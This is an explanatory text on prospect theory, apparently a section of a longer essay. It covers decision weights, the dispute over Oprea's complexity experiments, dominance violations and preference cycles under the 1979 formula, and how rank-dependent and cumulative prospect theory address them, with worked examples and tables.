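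Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected that the questions were meant to train people, who improved as they went, and that the result depended on using medians. Even among participants with no errors, the mean values of the mirrors differed from expected value in the direction of prospect theory, and about 75 per cent of the deviations went that way. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, replied that the mean describes hardly anyone, since only about 3 per cent of answers for the mirror worth $2.50 were close to it. Both findings can hold because, among people who understood the task, most valued the mirrors correctly and most of the rest erred in the same direction. But random answers would also produce errors in that direction, so the means do not show whether the mistakes were systematic.

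Studies that used simple choices disagree. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made almost the same choices with lotteries as with mirrors. According to Data Colada, George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences between the two. But only half of Wu's participants took the 10 per cent gamble, which is weak support for overweighting at that probability.

The largest study so far supports the critics on the question of confusion. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people, including one with 1,200 that closely followed Oprea's design. Participants chose between a simple payment and a bag of tickets with different amounts on them. The bag paid the amount on one random ticket in the risky version and the average of all the tickets in the riskless version. In the riskless version, 60 per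 cent of choices were for the simple payment (50 per cent would mean no bias), and this fell to 53 per cent when a reminder stated that the task involved no risk. In the risky version, it was 78 per cent without the extra reminders and 76 per cent with them.

Even with the reminder, people chose the smaller payment in the riskless tasks 27 per cent of the time, but their mistakes no longer added up to much apparent risk aversion. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people had made similar choices in the riskless and risky tasks mostly because they mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones. Because the study examined risk aversion and the common ratio effect, its results cast doubt on Oprea's method but do not measure the weight of a very small probability.

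Decision weights could still describe choice accurately even if people do treat mirrors like lotteries. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented their weights as rational, and drew on principles of perception that apply without risk. On this view, complexity would help to explain probability weighting rather than replace it. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada*, also says that it is not quite right to read the experiment as a rejection of prospect theory, which has always been descriptive. Oprea concludes that policymakers should not treat these weights as part of people's preferences. For example, if overweighting is a mistake, a homeowner who pays 100 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of losing 5,000 needs help with the arithmetic rather than cheaper insurance.

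## Why the weights can favour a worse gamble

With the example weights, π(p) = 0.02 + 0.9p, a person can prefer a gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative. Let C be a .40 chance of 100, and let A be a .20 chance of 100 plus a .20 chance of 95. Both give a .40 chance of at least 95, but A gives only half as good a chance of 100. C therefore stochastically dominates A, which means that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every outcome level, and a higher chance for some level. Yet if v(x) = x, equation 1 ranks A first:

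V(C) = π(.40) × 100 = .38 × 100 = 38

V(A) = π(.20) × 100 + π(.20) × 95 = 20 + 19 = 39

Two separate .20 chances have a total weight of .40, while a single .40 chance has a weight of .38. The extra weight adds about 2 to A's value, and cutting one of its prizes by 5 subtracts only 1. A stays ahead as long as its smaller prize is above 90.

### Why dominance requires linear weights

Kahneman and Tversky show that the problem is general. Take two gains, x and y, with x the larger. One prospect gives x with probability p and y with probability q. The other gives them with probabilities p′ and q′, where p′ is smaller than p but the total chance of winning is the same and below 1. The first prospect dominates, because more of its probability is on the larger prize. If equation 1 is to rank it higher, then

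π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y) > π(p′)v(x) + π(q′)v(y)

and therefore

[π(p) − π(p′)] / [π(q′) − π(q)] > v(y)/v(x)

As y approaches x, the right-hand side approaches 1. Going from p′ to p must then add at least as much weight as going from q to q′, which is an equal step in probability. The same argument works with the steps exchanged, so both steps must add the same weight. Kahneman and Tversky conclude that either π is essentially linear or some choices violate dominance.

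The example function is a straight line between 0 and 1, so it passes this test when all four probabilities are positive. It fails when q = 0, as in C, because the weight jumps to .02 as soon as a second prize becomes possible. A jump at certainty does not cause this problem under equation 2. Suppose that π(p) = 0.9p for every p below 1 and v(x) = x. A prospect with only gains is then worth nine-tenths of its average payoff plus one-tenth of its smallest gain, so a dominated prospect is never valued above the one that dominates it. These weights reproduce the majority choices in Problems 3 and 4. They cannot reproduce those in Problems 7 and 8, where neither option was certain, and they do not overweight small probabilities.

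Starmer credits Peter Fishburn (1978) with the result that the separable formula guarantees dominance only if every weight equals its probability. Even the jump at certainty can therefore make the formula favour a worse gamble. Many economists considered this a fatal flaw. Mark Machina, for instance, called any such theory unacceptable "as a descriptive or analytical model of behavior".

The violations get worse as the number of outcomes grows. Wakker gives the example of a lottery with 99 prizes, ranging from 1.00001 to 1.00099, and one outcome of nothing, each with a 1 per cent chance. With the functions that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, each 1 per cent chance has a weight of about .055, so the weights of the prizes add up to about 5.5. The lottery is then worth the same as a certain 6.9, more than six times its best prize. Wakker is criticising the separable formula, but the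 1979 theory gives the same value before editing, because the lottery includes a chance of winning nothing.

### What editing can repair

Combination removes the simplest cases. If both prizes in A were 100, the person would merge them into a .40 chance of 100, worth 38. But combination applies only to identical outcomes. If the smaller prize were 99.99, A would be worth almost 40, so raising that prize to 100 would lower A's value by almost 2.

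Rounding can help when prizes are as close as those in Wakker's lottery. Someone who rounds them all to 1 can merge them into a .99 chance of 1, which is worth .91 under the example weights. Rounding does not help with a gamble described in Fennema and Wakker's *Original and Cumulative Prospect Theory* (1997), which has twenty equally likely outcomes from −10 to 180 in steps of 10, with an average of 85. Each 5 per cent chance has a weight of .065 in the example function, so with v(x) = x the gamble is worth about 110. Fennema and Wakker find it very implausible that people would prefer this gamble to a sure 85.

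The main safeguard in the 1979 theory is that people search for dominated options and reject them without valuing them. Someone who notices that C is better than A therefore rejects A without comparing 38 with 39.

Whether people notice that one prospect dominates another can depend on whether they round the numbers during editing. Kahneman and Tversky's example is a choice between (500, .20; 101, .49) and (500, .15; 99, .51). If a person rounds the second part of each to an even chance of 100, the first prospect appears to dominate. It does, since it also gives the higher chance of winning at least 99 (.69 against .66). But rounding can also make a prospect appear to dominate when it does not. If the 101 and the 99 are swapped, the rounded prospects stay the same, but neither original prospect dominates. The first gives the higher chance of 500, while the second gives the higher chance of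 at least 101 (.66 against .20). A person who rounds would still reject the second prospect without evaluating it.

Kahneman and Tversky give no rule for when people notice dominance. In a later experiment of theirs, which Starmer describes, it depended on the layout. People chose between two boxes of coloured marbles. In both boxes, 90 per cent of the marbles paid nothing and 6 per cent paid $45. The rest differed:

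| Colour | Worse box | Better box |
|---|---|---|
| Green (1 per cent) | win $30 | win $45 |
| Blue (1 per cent) | lose $15 | lose $10 |
| Yellow (2 per cent) | lose $15 | lose $15 |

All 88 people chose the better box. The experimenters then gave marbles with the same payoff the same colour, so that 3 per cent of the marbles in the worse box lost $15 and 7 per cent of those in the better box won $45. The colours no longer matched between the boxes, and 58 per cent of people chose the worse box.

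With the example weights and v(x) = x, the worse box is worth 3.50 and the better one 2.88, which matches the majority's choice. The 1979 theory can therefore explain both results if people noticed the dominance only in the first version. But combination also merges equal payoffs. If people had combined outcomes before looking for dominance, they would have turned the easy version into the hard one.

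### Preference cycles

Rejecting dominated options prevents direct violations of dominance but can make preferences go round in a circle. Let B be a .50 chance of 82. Its weight is .47, so it is worth 38.54, between A and C:

| Choice | Reason | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 39 against 38.54 | A |
| B or C | 38.54 against 38 | B |
| A or C | C dominates A | C |

These preferences violate transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If all three gambles are offered together, a person who notices that C dominates A drops A and then chooses B, even though they would choose A over B if C were not offered.

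The economist John Quiggin (1982) called such cycles an "undesirable result". *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* quotes a passage that gives two reasons for insisting on transitivity and dominance. Almost everyone accepts these principles, including people who sometimes violate them, and a theory must satisfy them to be consistent with the rest of economics.

Kahneman and Tversky had already accepted in 1979 that their weights must lead to inconsistencies that nobody would defend. They argued that people normally correct an inconsistency once they see it, but often have no chance to see it, and that the theory's anomalies should appear in those situations. This is a reasonable defence of a descriptive theory, which then predicts the anomalies Quiggin objected to.

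Starmer tested for the predicted cycles in *Cycling with Rules of Thumb* (1999) and reported strong evidence of them. He concluded that economists should judge descriptive theories by evidence rather than by principles of rational choice.

Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, looked for a related cycle and hardly found it. They used three gambles, each of which dominates the one below it:

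| Gamble | Prizes | Value with the example weights and v(x) = x |
|---|---|---|
| G+ | $96 (.90), $14 (.05), $12 (.05) | 81.85 |
| G0 | $96 (.90), $12 (.10) | 81.72 |
| G− | $96 (.85), $90 (.05), $12 (.10) | 83.01 |

In earlier studies, about 70 per cent of undergraduates had chosen G− over G+. If people miss that G+ dominates G− but notice dominance in the simpler comparisons with G0, their choices will form a cycle: G+ over G0, G0 over G−, and G− over G+. The 100 participants completed repeated blocks of 40 problems, and a few played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Each block contained two versions of every key choice, so the researchers could use people's inconsistencies to separate mistakes from preferences. They estimated that 8 per cent of participants truly had the predicted cycle in the first block (95 per cent interval 0 to 21) and none in the last (0 to 5).

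Birnbaum and colleagues consider Starmer's evidence ambiguous, partly because its analysis did not separate mistakes from preferences in this way. Their own experiment is also an imperfect test of the 1979 theory. About 60 per cent of first-block choices between G0 and G− went to the dominated gamble, so most people missed the dominance even in a comparison that was supposed to be simple. The results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when people notice it. They also don't cover cycles like the one above, in which B neither dominates nor is dominated by another gamble.

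The most common pattern was to prefer G− to both other gambles and G+ to G0. The researchers put it at 57 per cent of participants in the first block. The table gives the same order, so the 1979 weights can explain this pattern if people do not notice that one gamble dominates another.

Combination does worse in a test that offered G+ and G− with some prizes split into separate entries, so that the probabilities matched line by line. If people combined identical prizes, the split would not change their choices, but the share of choices for the dominated gamble fell from 64 per cent to under 5 per cent. As with the marbles, people seem either to look for dominance in the gambles as presented or not to combine outcomes at all.

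Under equation 2, once a person has merged identical prizes, a gamble that pays $100 or $99 can never be worth more than a sure $100, and one that pays $102 or $101 can never be worth less than a sure $101. Birnbaum and colleagues therefore overstate their case in another example, where they say that under the 1979 theory people should prefer the first gamble.

### Weights that depend on rank

Quiggin's rank-dependent theory keeps the unequal weights but removes the violations by applying π to cumulative probabilities. An outcome's weight is π of the chance of getting that outcome or better, minus π of the chance of getting something better. In A, the prize of 100 has a weight of π(.20) = .20, and the prize of 95 has a weight of π(.40) − π(.20) = .18, so A is worth 20 + 17.1 = 37.1. The values of B and C do not change, so the order is B, C, A, and there is no cycle.

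Building up A's value in steps shows why this always works. A gives a .40 chance of at least 95 and a .20 chance of another 5, so its value is .38 × 95 + .20 × 5, which is again 37.1. A gamble that dominates A gives at least as high a chance of reaching each step, and π rises with p, so its value cannot be lower than A's. Wakker's lottery also falls to a sensible value, about .91 with the example weights.

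In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman adopted this method in cumulative prospect theory. As Fennema and Wakker explain, the new theory weights gains from the best outcome down and losses from the worst outcome up, and adds the two results. It also allows different weighting functions for gains and losses. For a prospect with two gains, it gives the same value as equation 2, which already weights the smaller gain by 1 − π(p).

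The two theories differ when there are more outcomes. In the gamble with twenty outcomes, the top prize of 180 still has a weight of .065, but the prize of 100 has a weight of π(.45) − π(.40) = .045, which is less than its probability. The cumulative theory therefore overweights only the extreme outcomes and values the gamble at about 80 instead of 110.

Cumulative prospect theory never favours a dominated option, so it does not need a search for such options, but it also cannot explain why people sometimes choose them. The majorities who chose the worse box of marbles and G− contradict it, whatever the shapes of v and π. So does what Starmer calls event-splitting, the finding that a chance of a prize tends to count for more when it is described as two smaller chances of the same prize. Weighting each chance separately would produce this effect if people did not combine the chances first.

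### Whether ranks matter

Ranks solved a theoretical problem, but whether people's weights depend on them is an empirical question. Fennema and Wakker found support for ranks in an experiment by the psychologist Lola Lopes. The experiment used a lottery with 21 tickets, three for each outcome from −$300 to $300 in steps of $100. Forty-two students compared pairs of improvements, each raising one ticket by $100. According to Fennema and Wakker, the choices favoured the cumulative formula over the original one, whatever the shape of π.

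Most other data cannot settle the question. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) note in *Supplement to “On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory”* that experiments designed to measure the weights have generally used gambles with two outcomes, for which the theories make the same predictions.

A more direct method is to estimate each person's v and π from two-outcome gambles and then predict what the same person will pay for three-outcome gambles. When researchers did this with 47 people, the result depended on the type of gamble. For 22 gambles with a chance of nothing, the 1979 formula's predictions were about 2 per cent too low for the median values, and the cumulative formula's were about 9 per cent too low. For 15 gambles with three gains, the cumulative formula's predictions were almost exactly right on average, and the separable formula's were about 4 per cent too high. Equation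 2 would have given different predictions from the separable formula, so the second comparison is not evidence against the 1979 theory.

Bernheim and Sprenger designed a test that needs no estimates of v or π. Suppose a gamble pays X with probability .40, Y with probability .30 and Z, the lowest prize, with probability .30. The test measures how far Z can fall, when Y rises by 5, before the gamble is no better than it was. With the 1992 weighting function and v(x) = x, the cumulative theory predicts 3.4 if X is below Y. If X is above Y, it predicts only 1.8, because Y is no longer the top prize and loses almost half its weight. In the 1979 theory, Y has the same weight in both cases.

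People's answers did not depend on the rank of X, which counts against the cumulative theory. Under the 1979 formula, whose weights do not depend on rank, splitting one prize into two slightly different ones should make a gamble more attractive, as it does with A. But Bernheim and Sprenger did not find the dominance violations that this predicts. To reconcile the two findings, they suggested that people find a gamble less attractive when it has more outcomes, because they dislike complexity, and that this offsets the extra weight.

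Wakker objects that the task captured shortcuts instead of preferences. This is plausible because X is the same before and after the change, so anyone who cancels what the two gambles share, as Kahneman and Tversky said people do, will give an answer that cannot depend on the rank of X. However, the objection also limits the cumulative theory, which assumes that people value each gamble as a whole. Bernheim and Sprenger defended their work in a 2023 reply, and Wakker responded by accusing them of fallacies and miscitations.

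Mononen (2025) derives the separable formula, in which weights don't depend on the ranks of outcomes, from conditions on preferences. The main condition, trade-off consistency, is a stronger version of a condition behind the cumulative theory. Roughly, if one choice implies that going from 10 to 20 matters as much as going from 50 to 70, other choices must imply the same. The separable formula requires this across all choices, while the cumulative theory requires it only when the outcomes keep their ranks. An experiment could therefore look for inconsistencies that appear only when ranks change.
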